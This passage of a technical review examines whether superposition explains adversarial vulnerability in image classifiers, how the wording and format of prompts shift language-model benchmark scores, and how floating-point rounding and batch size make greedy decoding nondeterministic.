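$$(QW_e)^{\mathsf T}(Qw_t-Qw_s)=W_e^{\mathsf T}(w_t-w_s),$$

because $Q^{\mathsf T}Q$ is the identity. A rotation leaves all the angles between features unchanged, so the two networks have the same best perturbation even if their individual neurons look completely different.

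This could explain why Szegedy and colleagues' perturbations transferred between networks trained on separate halves of a digit dataset. Both halves contain the same correlations, which could lead to similar overlaps between features. The same explanation would fit Ilyas and colleagues' relabelling experiments, in which networks learned to classify real photographs from perturbations alone. Gorton and Lewis suggest that those perturbations contained interfering combinations of useful features.

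The two explanations disagree about what makes a feature fragile. Ilyas and colleagues define fragility independently of the network that uses the feature. Stevinson and colleagues argue that the same feature could be robust in a network that stores it separately and fragile in one where it overlaps with features that affect the decision.

### The test on vision transformers

A vision transformer divides an image into patches and processes them much as a language model processes tokens. Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers on CIFAR-10 and other photo datasets, adding a narrow layer just before the logits. For the ten classes of CIFAR-10, this bottleneck had 2, 3, 5 or 10 dimensions. Narrower bottlenecks force more overlap between the class directions.

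For each successful attack, the researchers compared, across classes, the overlap of the class direction $w_c$ with $w_t-w_s$ and an estimate of how much the pixel change raises or lowers that class's logit. The overlaps depend only on the last layer's weights. The researchers left out the original and target classes, since any successful attack has to affect those. In one case, a perturbation that turned "truck" into "car" also lowered the logit for "horse" and raised the one for "ship", as expected from the overlaps.

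With two dimensions, the average correlation between the lists was 0.89, and with ten it was 0.16. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the correlation was 0.61 with 20 dimensions and 0.34 with 100. Part of this pattern follows from the experiment's design. In a two-dimensional bottleneck, two numbers determine all ten logits, so an attack that changes the logits for "truck" and "car" largely determines how the others change.

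Accuracy under attack is much weaker evidence that this overlap makes the networks vulnerable. Widening the CIFAR-10 bottleneck from two to ten dimensions cut the average absolute cosine between class directions from 0.61 to 0.12. Yet accuracy under perturbations of up to 2/255 per pixel value rose only from 11.5% to 13.8%, while accuracy on unaltered images rose from 57.6% to 89.1%. Stevinson and colleagues note that accuracy on blurred and noisy images rose along with ordinary accuracy, and conclude that low capacity alone does not explain the vulnerability to attack. But removing most of the overlap in the last layer also did not make these networks robust to attack. Features in earlier layers may still have overlapped, which the experiment did not test.

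A network can also develop a bottleneck that nobody built into it. The researchers trained vision transformers without the narrow layer but with increasing weight decay, which shrinks the weights during training. The last hidden state had 384 dimensions, but the number needed to account for 95% of its variation fell from 29 to 6, while the correlation between the two lists rose from 0.14 to 0.79. So a layer's nominal width can be a poor guide to how much room its features have.

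Vision transformers trained on CIFAR-10 from different random seeds had similar overlaps between classes. This similarity disappeared when the researchers fine-tuned a network on CIFAR-10 after pretraining it on about 15 million ImageNet photographs. The fine-tuned network's accuracy was close to 100%, and its class directions were about equally far apart, in an order that varied from run to run. The researchers suggest that networks trained only on CIFAR-10 arrange their classes alike because the same classes are hard to distinguish. If so, shared overlaps in the last layer would not explain why adversarial examples transfer between highly accurate networks.

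### When robust networks use more features

If superposition were the main cause of vulnerability, adversarial training should consistently reduce it. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, tested this prediction in several kinds of image classifier. They used sparse autoencoders to estimate how many features a layer effectively uses. If $p_i$ is feature $i$'s share of the total activation over many inputs, the effective number is

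$$F=\exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i\Big).$$

Four equally active features give $F=4$. If one of them accounts for 97% of the activation and the others for 1% each, $F$ is only about 1.2. Dividing $F$ by the number of neurons gives the researchers' measure of superposition. In small networks where they could calculate superposition directly from the weights, this measure had a correlation of 0.94 with the direct calculation.

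Adversarial training raised the effective number of features to as much as twice its original value in tasks with two classes, but lowered it by up to 60% in tasks with ten classes, especially in early layers. The effect also depended on network size. Networks with a single hidden layer of 8 units lost features in every task, while those with 512 units gained features even with ten classes. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, early layers lost features and later ones gained them.

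These results contradict the simple prediction that robust networks always have less superposition. They conflict less clearly with the idea that interference makes networks vulnerable, because $F$ measures how evenly activation is spread over features, not the angles between them. A wide network may have spare dimensions for adding features with little overlap. It could also rearrange its features so that the ones that matter for the decision interfere less, even as the total number of features grows.

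The different results for ResNet-18 may also be compatible. Gorton and Lewis found signs of less superposition after adversarial training on ImageNet, which has a thousand classes. Bereska and colleagues found more features in the later layers after adversarial training on only ten classes. In their experiments, harder tasks generally pushed networks towards fewer features. But the two studies used different measures, and neither directly measured interference between the features that decide the answer.

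### What would decide the matter in full-size networks

The artificial tasks show that superposition can be enough to make a network vulnerable. Stevinson and colleagues do not claim that it is necessary, and Goodfellow and colleagues found evidence that it is not. Perturbations fooled their linear classifier, which has no hidden layer in which features could overlap. It is still unknown how much of the vulnerability of large networks comes from superposition.

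The most direct test would change the overlap between features in a large network while keeping its training data, size and ordinary accuracy the same. If superposition is a major cause, successful attacks should need larger perturbations when features overlap less. The bottleneck experiment comes close, but it changed the overlap only between classes in the last layer, and ordinary accuracy changed too. A better version would reduce overlap throughout the network, which requires a reliable way to find the features in its intermediate layers.

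A second test would use measured overlaps to predict which features an attack will exploit, then make those features perpendicular to the ones that decide the answer. Attacks should then stop using them, as they did with the isolated class in the artificial task. If attackers found equally small perturbations that used other features, interference would explain the form of an attack but not why the network is vulnerable.

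Transfer between networks offers a third test, because networks can learn the same features from the same data but arrange them differently. If interference explains transfer, perturbations should transfer less between such networks than between networks with similar arrangements. If transfer depends only on which fragile features the networks have learned, the arrangement should make little difference.

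## Sensitivity of language models to the wording and format of prompts

Prompt sensitivity is the change in a language model's output when someone rewords or reformats a prompt without changing its meaning. Typing errors, line breaks and synonyms can lower a model's accuracy by several percentage points, and sometimes by far more. These changes occur in ordinary use, whereas an attacker has to search for the perturbation that fools an image classifier.

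### How one space changes the input

Researchers can shrink a perturbation of an image until the network hardly responds, but an edit to text cannot be smaller than adding, removing or replacing one character. Even that may cause the tokeniser, the software that cuts text into tokens, to produce a different list of tokens.

Many tokenisers treat a word with a space in front of it as a different token from the same word without one. Such a tokeniser might split "Answer: B" into "Answer", ":" and " B". With two spaces after the colon, the list becomes "Answer", ":", " " and " B". A typing error can also turn one token into several, as when "Question" is mistyped as "Quesiton" and split into pieces such as "Qu", "es" and "iton".

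How far an edit moves the input depends on the trained embeddings, not on how minor the edit looks. An extra token also shifts every later token by one position. In most current language models, each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions, so the hidden states before the edit stay the same, but every later one can change, including the last one, which the model uses to predict the next token. The answer may still stay the same, because training can teach a model to respond to both versions alike. However, Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, name tokenisation as a plausible reason why typing errors lower accuracy.

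### Measuring sensitivity question by question

Many studies report the spread, which is the accuracy with the best format minus the accuracy with the worst. The spread can miss changes that cancel out. For example, if a model gets only the first of two questions right in one format and only the second right in another, its accuracy is 50% in both and the spread is zero, even though changing the format changed whether each answer was correct.

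Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, avoid this problem by comparing results for the same question. Let $Y$ be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Its variance over all questions $D$ and all versions of the prompt $P$ splits into two parts:

$$\mathrm{Var}(Y)=\mathrm{Var}_D\big(\mathbb{E}_P[Y\mid D]\big)+\mathbb{E}_D\big[\mathrm{Var}_P(Y\mid D)\big].$$

The first part measures how much the questions differ in difficulty. The second part measures how much the result for a given question varies with the prompt. The brittleness score is the second part's share of the total. In the example with two questions, the first part is 0 and the second is 0.25, so the score is 100%.

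The researchers ran each version of a prompt only once, so their score includes any variation that would occur between runs of the same prompt. They therefore treat the score as an upper bound on the effect of the edits.

### Separators, typos and padding

In 2023, Sclar and colleagues found accuracy gaps of up to 76 points between prompt formats that differed only in details such as separators, capital letters and spacing (cited in Sadrieh, *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, 2026).

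Many tests show a model several solved examples before the question. In *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) varied only the character between those examples, trying 30 symbols, including the line break. Guessing would give a score of about 25% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects.

| Model | Accuracy with best separator | Accuracy with worst separator | Spread in points |
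|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 51.99% (line break) | 33.68% (&) | 18.31 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 65.02% (!) | 41.53% (#) | 23.49 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 60.16% (!) | 30.79% (?) | 29.37 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 80.23% (!) | 64.18% (closing bracket) | 16.05 |
| GPT-4o | 78.59% (@) | 32.97% (?) | 45.63 |

Su and colleagues could make any model in their ranking come first by choosing the separator. But the spread depends on the two most extreme of the 30 symbols. GPT-4o averaged 69.3% with a standard deviation of 8.8 points. Its result with the question mark was more than four standard deviations below that average, and this one symbol accounts for over half of the variance. The effect also depends on the test, and on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, the spreads of the four open models were only 1.8 to 10.5 points.

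The separator seems to affect whether a model can find what it needs in the examples. When Llama-3.1-8B had to look up an entry in a list, its accuracy ranged from 0% to 95% depending on the separator. The model's attention score for the correct entry was 25% higher with line breaks than with spaces.

Romanou and colleagues edited the questions themselves in six multiple-choice benchmarks. Word-level edits included typos, extra spaces, and split or merged words. Padding edits put spaces, quotation marks or line breaks around the prompt. Other edits added context, such as a persona, or paraphrased the question. A language model checked samples of the edits, and people checked the riskiest ones. In 99.8% of judged cases, the edit kept all the crucial information. The table shows how many points of accuracy each model lost, averaged over the benchmarks, under the most harmful edit of each kind,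 which lowers accuracy more than a typical edit does.

| Model | Word-level edits | Padding | Added context | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.49 | 1.87 | 1.56 | 0.38 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.32 | 0.77 | 4.75 | 5.66 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.54 | 5.41 | 0.83 | 0.49 |
| Qwen3-8B | 8.50 | 16.47 | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| Qwen3-4B | 9.27 | 7.17 | 0.79 | 1.18 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 7.49 | 6.65 | 1.88 | 0.88 |
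| Llama-3.1-70B | 7.08 | 10.51 | 5.31 | −0.01 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.42 | 21.61 | 14.78 | 0.00 |

The brittleness score was roughly one half for most of the open models and above one quarter for the two commercial ones. The effects of edits can also add up. On MMLU, some pairs of edits lowered Qwen3-8B's accuracy by up to about 45%.

A single edit changed the ranking of the six open models in 63% of cases. This figure overstates the disruption, because it counts even a swap of two neighbouring models, which leaves a rank correlation of 0.94. Some edits changed the order more. When the prompt contained no solved examples, padding with quotation marks or line breaks lowered the average correlation to between 0.63 and 0.67.

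### Synonyms and sentence structure

Kostić and colleagues tested the effects of vocabulary and grammar changes separately. They had a language model rewrite three benchmarks, once by replacing words with synonyms and once by rearranging sentences, for example from active to passive. They then tested 23 models. Synonyms lowered accuracy on MMLU by 7.72 points on average, and rearranged sentences lowered it by 1.64. The gap was smaller on SQuAD, where a model has to find an answer in a passage. Synonyms lowered the average word-overlap score by 3.38 points, and rearranged sentences lowered it by 2.72.

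The researchers conclude that models rely more on surface patterns of words than on abstract grammatical structure. Their own example suggests a simpler cause for part of the loss on MMLU, which is that some synonyms remove information that helps to identify the answer. The correct answer to a question about the psychologist Abraham Maslow was originally "Hierarchy of needs", the established name of his theory, but the rewritten version changes it to "Ladder of necessities". A student who knew the theory by name might hesitate too.

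The paraphrases in *Brittlebench* support the same conclusion. They lowered the scores of seven of the eight models by 1.2 points or less on average, although GPT-5's score fell by 5.66. Romanou and colleagues warn that paraphrases written by a language model may standardise the wording and so make a question easier. Together, the two studies suggest that the choice of synonyms matters a great deal, and that an average loss from rewording means little unless the actual rewordings are known.

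The models' rankings were more stable in this study. Kendall's tau, which measures agreement between rankings and equals 1 when they are identical, was 0.98 for MMLU after the synonym edits and 0.99 after the grammatical ones. It was 0.93 and 0.87 for SQuAD, and 0.89 and 0.87 for AMEGA, a benchmark of clinical cases. Models can therefore lose a lot of accuracy and keep almost the same ranking if they all lose about the same amount.

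### Larger and newer models

Larger models are not always less sensitive to prompt edits. In *Brittlebench*, Llama-3.1-8B lost an average of 11.5 points across the four kinds of edit, while the two Llama models with 70 billion weights lost 5.7 and 4.2. Among the Qwen models, however, the 8-billion-weight model lost more than the 4-billion-weight one. Claude Opus 4.5 lost the least, 2.6 points, but GPT-5 lost 5.1, more than the smallest Qwen model. Much of the difference between models comes from padding; under word-level edits, every model lost between 6.5 and 9.4 points.

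Romanou and colleagues allowed GPT-5 only minimal reasoning, so it might do better with more. In a separate test, they asked Claude Opus 4.5 to reason in writing before answering. Typos, missing common words and extra spaces still lowered its score by 2.38 points, compared with 2.79 without the written reasoning. The models in these studies date from 2025 or earlier, so the figures don't measure how sensitive later models are.

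Su and colleagues state that robustness to separators does not improve with scale, but their results are mixed. Llama-3.1-70B had a smaller spread than Llama-3.1-8B on MMLU and ARC-Challenge, but a larger one on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge (40 points against 29.1).

Kostić and colleagues found that larger models lost more accuracy on MMLU after synonym replacement, with a correlation of 0.84 between size and loss. But a model that scores near chance has little accuracy to lose. Llama-3.2-1B scored 25.7% on the original questions, about the level of guessing, and lost 0.9 points. Llama-3.3-70B lost 17% of its accuracy above 25%, while Llama-3.1-8B lost 21%, so the larger model does not look more fragile by this measure. On SQuAD and AMEGA, larger models lost less even in absolute terms.

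### Distances between hidden states

Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, propose an explanation based on derivatives. Let $h_0$ and $h_1$ be the hidden states that two prompts with the same meaning produce at some layer, and let $\pi(y\mid h)$ be the probability that the rest of the network then gives to the next token $y$. If the two states are close together, the derivative at $h_0$ predicts how much the log probability differs:

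$$\log\pi(y\mid h_1)-\log\pi(y\mid h_0)\;\approx\;\nabla_h\log\pi(y\mid h_0)^{\mathsf T}(h_1-h_0).$$

The product of two vectors is never larger than the product of their lengths, so the size of this difference is at most about

$$\|\nabla_h\log\pi(y\mid h_0)\|\;\|h_1-h_0\|.$$

The first factor measures how steeply the output changes with the hidden state, and the second measures how far apart the two prompts' hidden states are. If a model had learned to map equivalent prompts to almost the same hidden state, the second factor would be small and the outputs would be similar.

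Liu and Chu conclude that language models are sensitive to prompt wording because they disperse similar inputs instead of clustering them. They put questions from four multiple-choice datasets into 12 templates and ran them through eleven models with at most 4 billion weights. In Llama-3.2-3B, the distance between equivalent prompts grew from near zero in the first layers to about 70 in the last. The gradient shrank across the layers, but the product of distance and gradient still rose. An image classifier they trained for comparison moved pictures of the same class closer together through most of its layers.

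The comparison is weaker than it looks because the researchers scaled every list of features to length 1 before measuring distances for the image classifier, but not for the language models. If hidden states get longer from layer to layer, the distances between them grow even when the angles stay the same. Two prompts that end with the same token also start with similar embeddings at the last position, so the distance there has little room to shrink.

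A large upper bound does not prove a large effect either. If the gradient has length 0.1 and the hidden states are 70 apart, the bound is 7, which would allow the probability to change by a factor of about 1,100. But as with perturbations of images, only a difference that points exactly along the gradient has the full effect. For a random direction in 3,000 dimensions, the expected change is closer to 0.13, or a factor of 1.14.

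The bound also relies on an approximation for small distances, which is not guaranteed to hold at a distance of 70. The bound's rise through the layers does not make the output more sensitive. The difference between the two prompts' outputs is the same whichever layer the calculation starts from, so a valid low bound at an early layer would still apply no matter how large the later bounds became.

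Liu and Chu offer two further kinds of evidence. First, within each family of models, those with a higher average bound also scored higher on a standard measure of prompt sensitivity, the average difference in correctness between pairs of prompts for the same question. However, each family contains only two or three models. Second, in an intervention experiment, they ran one prompt, replaced its hidden state at a chosen layer with that of an equivalent prompt, and let the remaining layers continue. They then compared the result with the equivalent prompt's normal output.

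For Qwen1.5-4B on ARC-Challenge, the log probability of the correct answer normally differed by 2.49 between the prompts, a factor of about 12 in probability. Replacing the hidden state a quarter of the way through the network reduced the difference to 1.66. Replacing it halfway through reduced the difference to 1.06, and replacing it three quarters of the way through reduced it to 0.73, a factor of about 2. The same pattern appeared in all eleven models and all four datasets.

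These results confirm that the wording affects the output through the hidden states, as it must in any such network. Copying a state removes every difference between the two versions, so the experiment doesn't show whether sensitivity depends on the distance between the states or only on the part of the difference that points along the gradient. A more precise test would bring the states closer together in directions that barely affect the output. If distance itself were the cause, sensitivity should still fall.

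The templates were not perfectly equivalent either. Some ended with "Answer:" or asked for a single letter, while others stopped after the last option. When a prompt stops there, a model may reasonably continue with something other than a letter. This lowers the probability of the correct letter even if the model would still give the right answer in a full sentence.

### How much comes from scoring

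A marking program that accepts only "B" will reject "The answer is B", so if a new prompt format makes a model write full sentences, its measured accuracy can fall sharply even though it chooses the same answers. *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) raises this objection in its title, questioning whether prompt sensitivity is a flaw of the models or an artefact of how researchers evaluate them.

Kostić and colleagues scored the same SQuAD answers in three ways, which allows a partial check. Exact match requires the expected words, F1 gives credit for overlapping words, and semantic answer similarity gives credit for paraphrases. Averaged over the 23 models, synonym replacement lowered exact match by 4.2 points, F1 by 3.4 and semantic similarity by 1.8. The loss in points under the most lenient method was therefore less than half the loss under exact match.

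But lenient scores also start much closer to 100, so a smaller drop in points can be a larger relative increase in the shortfall from a perfect score. Llama-3.3-70B scored 82.3 on exact match and lost 5.1 points, which increased its shortfall by 29%. It scored 95.9 on semantic similarity and lost 1.9 points, which increased its shortfall by 46%. The semantic similarity score fell for all 23 models, with both synonyms and rearranged sentences. Strict matching can explain some, but not all, of the sensitivity measured on this benchmark.

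Confusion about the layout may explain more of the separator results. Before the solved examples, Su and colleagues added one line naming the character that separated them. This raised Llama-3.1-70B's average accuracy over all the separators on CommonsenseQA from 52.2% to 77.8%. Qwen2.5-7B gained only 1.5 points on CommonsenseQA but 14.2 on MMLU. The questions stayed the same, so the models must already have had much of the knowledge they had seemed to lack. For a user this is still a failure, since a person would not need to be told what the separator was.

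Scoring can hide sensitivity as well as exaggerate it. Some tests compute the probability of each listed option instead of having the model write an answer, and count the question as correct if the right option is the most probable. Sadrieh points out that the right option can remain the most probable by a small margin in every format while the model's written answers change considerably, and therefore prefers a score based on the words that the written answer shares with a reference answer. However, that score can exaggerate sensitivity by penalising harmless changes in phrasing. A score based on meaning is more informative when a person reads the answers, but a program that extracts a letter from each answer will fail whenever the form changes.

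### Training on many wordings

Fine-tuning a model on many versions of each prompt does not always make it more robust. Su and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B on text with randomly varied separators and saw no improvement in robustness, perhaps because the training data contained no prompts with solved examples.

Sadrieh's master's thesis tests a broader range of methods on four Llama and Qwen models with 0.6 to 8 billion weights. The training data came from 48 datasets with several human-written templates each, and the tests used 11 datasets from other kinds of task. Sadrieh first asked whether some templates are simply better than others. For each question, the local span is the best score under any template minus the worst, averaged over all questions. The global span compares the templates' average scores instead. The share of sensitivity that no fixed ranking of templates can explain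 is

$$\rho=1-\frac{\text{global span}}{\text{local span}}.$$

In the example with two questions and two formats, the local span is 1, the global span is 0, and $\rho$ is 100%. In the experiments, $\rho$ averaged 54%. It was 15% on HellaSwag, a sentence-completion test, because a few templates did badly on almost every question. On other tests, the best template for one question was often a poor choice for another, so a developer cannot remove the sensitivity just by finding a better template.

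Different wordings of the same examples also pull the weights in different directions during training. In Llama-3.2-1B, the gradients for different templates were broadly similar, with an average cosine similarity of 0.54. However, for 57% of the weights, at least two templates pushed in opposite directions, and averaging the gradients reduced their size by about a fifth. The 57% figure overstates the disagreement, because a weight is counted even if only one of up to 15 templates pushes it the opposite way from the rest.

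Sadrieh's method, Prompt-TIES, resolves these conflicts separately for each weight. It sets the smallest 20% of each template's gradient entries to zero, picks the sign with the larger total magnitude, and averages only the gradients with that sign. If three templates give a weight gradients of 0.5, 0.4 and −0.3, ordinary averaging yields 0.2, while Prompt-TIES yields 0.45. A variant, Prompt-DARE, drops entries at random instead of by size.

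Both methods nearly halved the variance between wordings of the same question when training adjusted all of a model's weights, with little loss of accuracy. Ordinary training on many templates raised accuracy more but did not reliably reduce this variance. Two existing methods that add a penalty when a model responds differently to equivalent prompts did not reliably reduce it either, and their benefits on the training tasks did not extend to the new ones.

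Sadrieh adjusted all the weights only in the two smallest models, which have 0.6 billion and 1 billion weights. For the two models with 8 billion weights, Sadrieh used LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights fixed. Sadrieh does not claim the same improvement for those two models. It is therefore uncertain whether the remedy would work for the much larger models that most people use.

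## Rounding errors, chaos and diverging text

A language model can answer the same prompt differently between runs even under greedy decoding, in which the software always picks the token with the highest logit. The weights and input tokens are the same, and no step is random by design, but the hardware may round its sums differently, which occasionally changes which token has the highest logit.

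### Sums that depend on their order

Computers store numbers with limited precision. BF16, a common format for running language models, uses 16 bits per number and keeps seven binary digits after the leading one. Between 1 and 2, neighbouring BF16 numbers are 1/128 (about 0.0078) apart, and the hardware rounds each result to the nearest one.

*Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) adds 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in two different orders. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, and adding 1 gives 1.0043, which the hardware rounds up to 1.0078 because that is slightly closer than 1. Adding 0.0016 and 1 first gives 1.0016, which rounds to 1. Adding 0.0027 then gives 1.0027, which also rounds to 1. FP32, a 32-bit format with 23 binary digits after the leading one, gives the same result in both orders here, though not for every sum.

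Each entry of a hidden state depends on sums of many terms. A GPU, the type of chip that runs most language models, splits each sum into blocks, adds up the blocks in parallel and combines the results. The split can change with the type of GPU, the number of GPUs that share the work, and the batch size, which is the number of requests they process together.

### How server load changes the result

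Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) attributes varying answers mainly to batch size, which changes with the load on the server. A user who sends the same prompt twice might share a batch with three other requests the first time and thirty the second. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) explains that this changes the size and order of the blocks in each sum. Servers that run on other kinds of chip have the same problem. A common explanation was that a GPU's parallel processors finish in an unpredictable order. The Thinking Machines Lab paper rejects this as the main cause because a typical pass through a language model contains no "atomic add", the operation that adds results in whatever order they arrive (quoted in Willison, 2025).

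Thinking Machines Lab's remedy is a set of GPU programs that always split a sum the same way, whatever the batch size. They cover matrix multiplication, attention and the normalisation steps that rescale hidden states. According to a thread on OpenAI's community forum about the lab's post, *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, repeated runs with these programs all produced the same completion, but a task that normally took 26 seconds took 42.

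The programs do not make different types of GPU produce the same results. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) presents a stricter method, ReproFuse, that produces identical bits across GPU types. ReproFuse restricts all arithmetic to a standardised operation that multiplies two numbers, adds a third and rounds once.

### From a rounding difference to a different text

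Rounding differences usually leave the text unchanged because the top token's lead over the runner-up is much larger than the error. Yuan and colleagues show what happens at a near tie. In one run, the leading candidates for the next token were "know", with a probability of 49.75%, and "have", with 43.91%. In another run on the same question, "have" had 46.65% and "know" had 46.64%, so the model wrote "have" instead.

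The probabilities in the first run correspond to a margin of about 0.125. Neighbouring BF16 numbers between 16 and 32 are also 0.125 apart, so a single rounding step can close the gap for logits of that size. From that token on, the inputs of the two runs differ by a whole word instead of a rounding error, and the continuations can quickly diverge.

This is more likely to happen in longer answers. If each token had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of changing, about 10% of 100-token answers would change somewhere, compared with 63% of 1,000-token answers and almost 100% of 10,000-token answers.

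Yuan and colleagues ran four models with 7 or 8 billion weights on 12 set-ups, covering every combination of two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and batch sizes of 8, 16 or 32. The table shows how much their results varied under greedy decoding on AIME'24, a test of 30 competition mathematics problems. The accuracy columns give the standard deviation of accuracy across set-ups, in percentage points. The length columns give the standard deviation of an answer's length across set-ups, in tokens, averaged over the problems. FP16 is another 16-bit format, which keeps ten binary digits after the leading one.

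| Model | Accuracy, BF16 | Accuracy, FP16 | Length, BF16 | Length, FP16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 9.15 | 5.74 | 9,190 | 5,990 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 4.60 | 6.00 | 9,349 | 7,822 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 | 0 | 211 | 48 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 | 1.30 | 119 | 50 |

With FP32, all of these standard deviations were zero. The two DeepSeek models are reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before they answer. They could write up to 32,768 tokens, against 2,048 for the other two, so their outputs had many more chances to diverge. The accuracy figures are coarse, because each of the 30 problems is worth 3.3 percentage points.

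A model can produce different text and still reach the same answer. On a test of 500 mathematics problems, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B produced diverging text for over 90% of them in BF16, compared with 2.2% in FP32, but the standard deviation of its accuracy in BF16 was only about 1 point. In *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback* (Jones, 2026), Qwen2.5-7B answered 256 school mathematics problems with a written chain of thought and greedy decoding, once in batches of 16 and once in batches of 8. Changing the batch size altered 2.3% of its final answers.

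FP32 takes about twice as much memory and time as BF16. Yuan and colleagues therefore propose LayerCast, which stores the weights in BF16 and converts them to FP32 just before each multiplication. It kept the share of diverging examples below 3.4% and used 34% less memory than full FP32. Higher precision shrinks the rounding errors, which makes a changed token less likely, while adding the numbers in a fixed order removes the difference between runs.

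### Three numerical regimes

Islam, Villarreal and colleagues (2026), in *Numerical Instability and Chaos*, examine what rounding does within a single pass. They move a prompt's embedding $x$ a distance $\varepsilon$ in a direction $v$ and measure the stretch

$$D(\varepsilon,v)=\frac{\|f(x+\varepsilon v)-f(x)\|}{\varepsilon},$$

where $f(x)$ is the final hidden state. In exact arithmetic, $D$ would approach the stretch given by the Jacobian as $\varepsilon$ shrinks. In Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-OSS-20B, it behaves differently at different scales.

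In the constant regime, the perturbation is so small that rounding removes it, and the output does not change at all. In the chaotic regime, rounding does not remove the perturbation, but rounding errors cause most of the change in the output, and the perturbation's direction hardly matters. In the signal-dominated regime, the perturbation outweighs the rounding errors, and the output changes most for perturbations along the directions that the Jacobian stretches most. Lower precision shifts the boundaries between the regimes towards larger perturbations.

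Islam and colleagues found that the limit of the constant regime was around $10^{-10}$ in all 4,096 directions they tested. If the Jacobian set this limit, the limit would vary enormously between directions. For the prompt "The capital of France is", the Jacobian of Llama-3.1-8B stretches the most sensitive direction by a factor of 615 and the least sensitive by a factor of almost zero.

They also moved prompts from two datasets in tiny steps along a sensitive direction and divided the change in the hidden state at each step by the length of the step. For Llama-3.1-8B on TruthfulQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, the median of this instability measure was 0 and the mean was 8.84 million. The two differ so much because most steps leave the hidden state exactly where it was, while an occasional step makes it jump. A jump of 0.00001 over a step of $10^{-12}$, for example, counts as an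 instability of ten million. The mean is therefore large mainly because the steps are tiny, and the reported maximum drift over a whole sweep was only 0.0146.

Another of their tests shows how rounding can distort a measurement of sensitivity. A single estimate of the stretch in the most sensitive direction was above 900, although the true value is 615. Averaging 100 estimates with a little added noise gave about 600.

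To find out whether such jumps can change the next token, Islam and colleagues chose an embedding at which the top two logits were almost equal. They recorded which token had the highest logit at each point on a grid around it, with points $10^{-10}$ apart. In the three planes they tested, between 15.4% and 16.3% of adjacent grid cells had different top tokens. If a single straight boundary had separated the two tokens, the figure would have been below 1%.

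The researchers deliberately started from a tie, so the 16% is not the chance that an ordinary prompt will get a different answer. For the prompts from the two datasets, the average margin was between 0.54 and 0.98. In three of the four combinations of model and dataset, the smallest margin in the sweep matched the average to four decimal places, so the jumps were far too small to change the token. The samples were also small, with 100 prompts per dataset for Llama-3.1-8B and 10 for GPT-OSS-20B. The grid cannot show how often an ordinary answer passes through a near tie.

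Islam and colleagues also suggest that numerical instability explains failure rates of 23% to 31% reported for systems of several cooperating language models, but they did not test any such system.

### What a Lyapunov exponent measures

Islam and colleagues use "chaotic" for an irregular response within one pass. In the theory of dynamical systems, the word describes the long-run behaviour of a rule applied again and again to its own result, $x_{t+1}=F(x_t)$. If two starting points differ by a tiny $\delta_0$, the difference after $t$ steps is roughly

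$$\|\delta_t\|\approx\|\delta_0\|\,e^{\lambda t},$$

where $\lambda$ is the largest Lyapunov exponent. If $\lambda$ is negative, the difference shrinks. If it is positive, the difference grows exponentially until it is about as large as the range of possible states. With $\lambda=0.1$, a difference of $10^{-10}$ takes about 230 steps to reach 1.

A chaotic system has a positive exponent, and its states stay bounded without settling into a repeating cycle. Repeatedly doubling a number gives a positive exponent, $\lambda=\ln 2\approx0.69$, but is not chaotic because the number grows without limit. The hat function, applied repeatedly to its own output, has the same exponent, but its values stay between 0 and 1, and from almost every starting point they never settle into a cycle.

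Real measurements cover only a limited number of steps. For $K$ steps, Farid (2026), in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, defines the finite-time exponent as

$$\Lambda_K=\frac1K\ln\big\|J(x_{K-1})\cdots J(x_0)\big\|,$$

where $J$ is the Jacobian of $F$. It is the average growth rate per step in the direction that the whole sequence stretches most.

Farid's survey traces the use of these ideas for deep networks to work by Poole and colleagues in 2016, who treated each layer as a step. They studied wide, fully connected networks with random weights. When two inputs are very close, each layer multiplies the squared distance between them by about

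$$\chi_1=\sigma_w^2\,\mathbb{E}\big[\phi'(\sqrt{Q^*}\,G)^2\big].$$

Here $\sigma_w^2$ sets the variance of the weights, $\phi'$ is the slope of the activation function, $Q^*$ is the squared signal size at which the layers settle, and $G$ is a standard normal variable. Nearby inputs converge if $\chi_1$ is below 1 (the ordered phase) and separate if it is above 1 (the chaotic phase). Over 50 layers, a $\chi_1$ of 0.9 shrinks the squared distance between two inputs to 0.5% of its original value, and a $\chi_1$ of 1.1 multiplies it by about 117.

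In the same year, Schoenholz and colleagues showed that signals can pass through many layers only near the transition, so very deep networks of this kind train successfully only there. These results describe networks before training, so they do not establish that a trained language model is chaotic when it writes text.

### Chaos in chains of thought

Jaca and colleagues looked for chaos in the chains of thought of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. They slightly perturbed the prompt's embeddings and compared the resulting runs. The model generated discrete tokens as usual, with greedy decoding.

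In about 90% of the pairs, both runs chose the same tokens at first and the distance between their hidden states stayed small or shrank, which gave a negative exponent, but then one token differed and the distance jumped. Jaca and colleagues fitted exponential growth curves to the distances, but the fits were generally poor. They conclude that the Lyapunov exponent has no robust overall estimate because tokens are discrete. They also measure how many tokens pass before the runs first differ.

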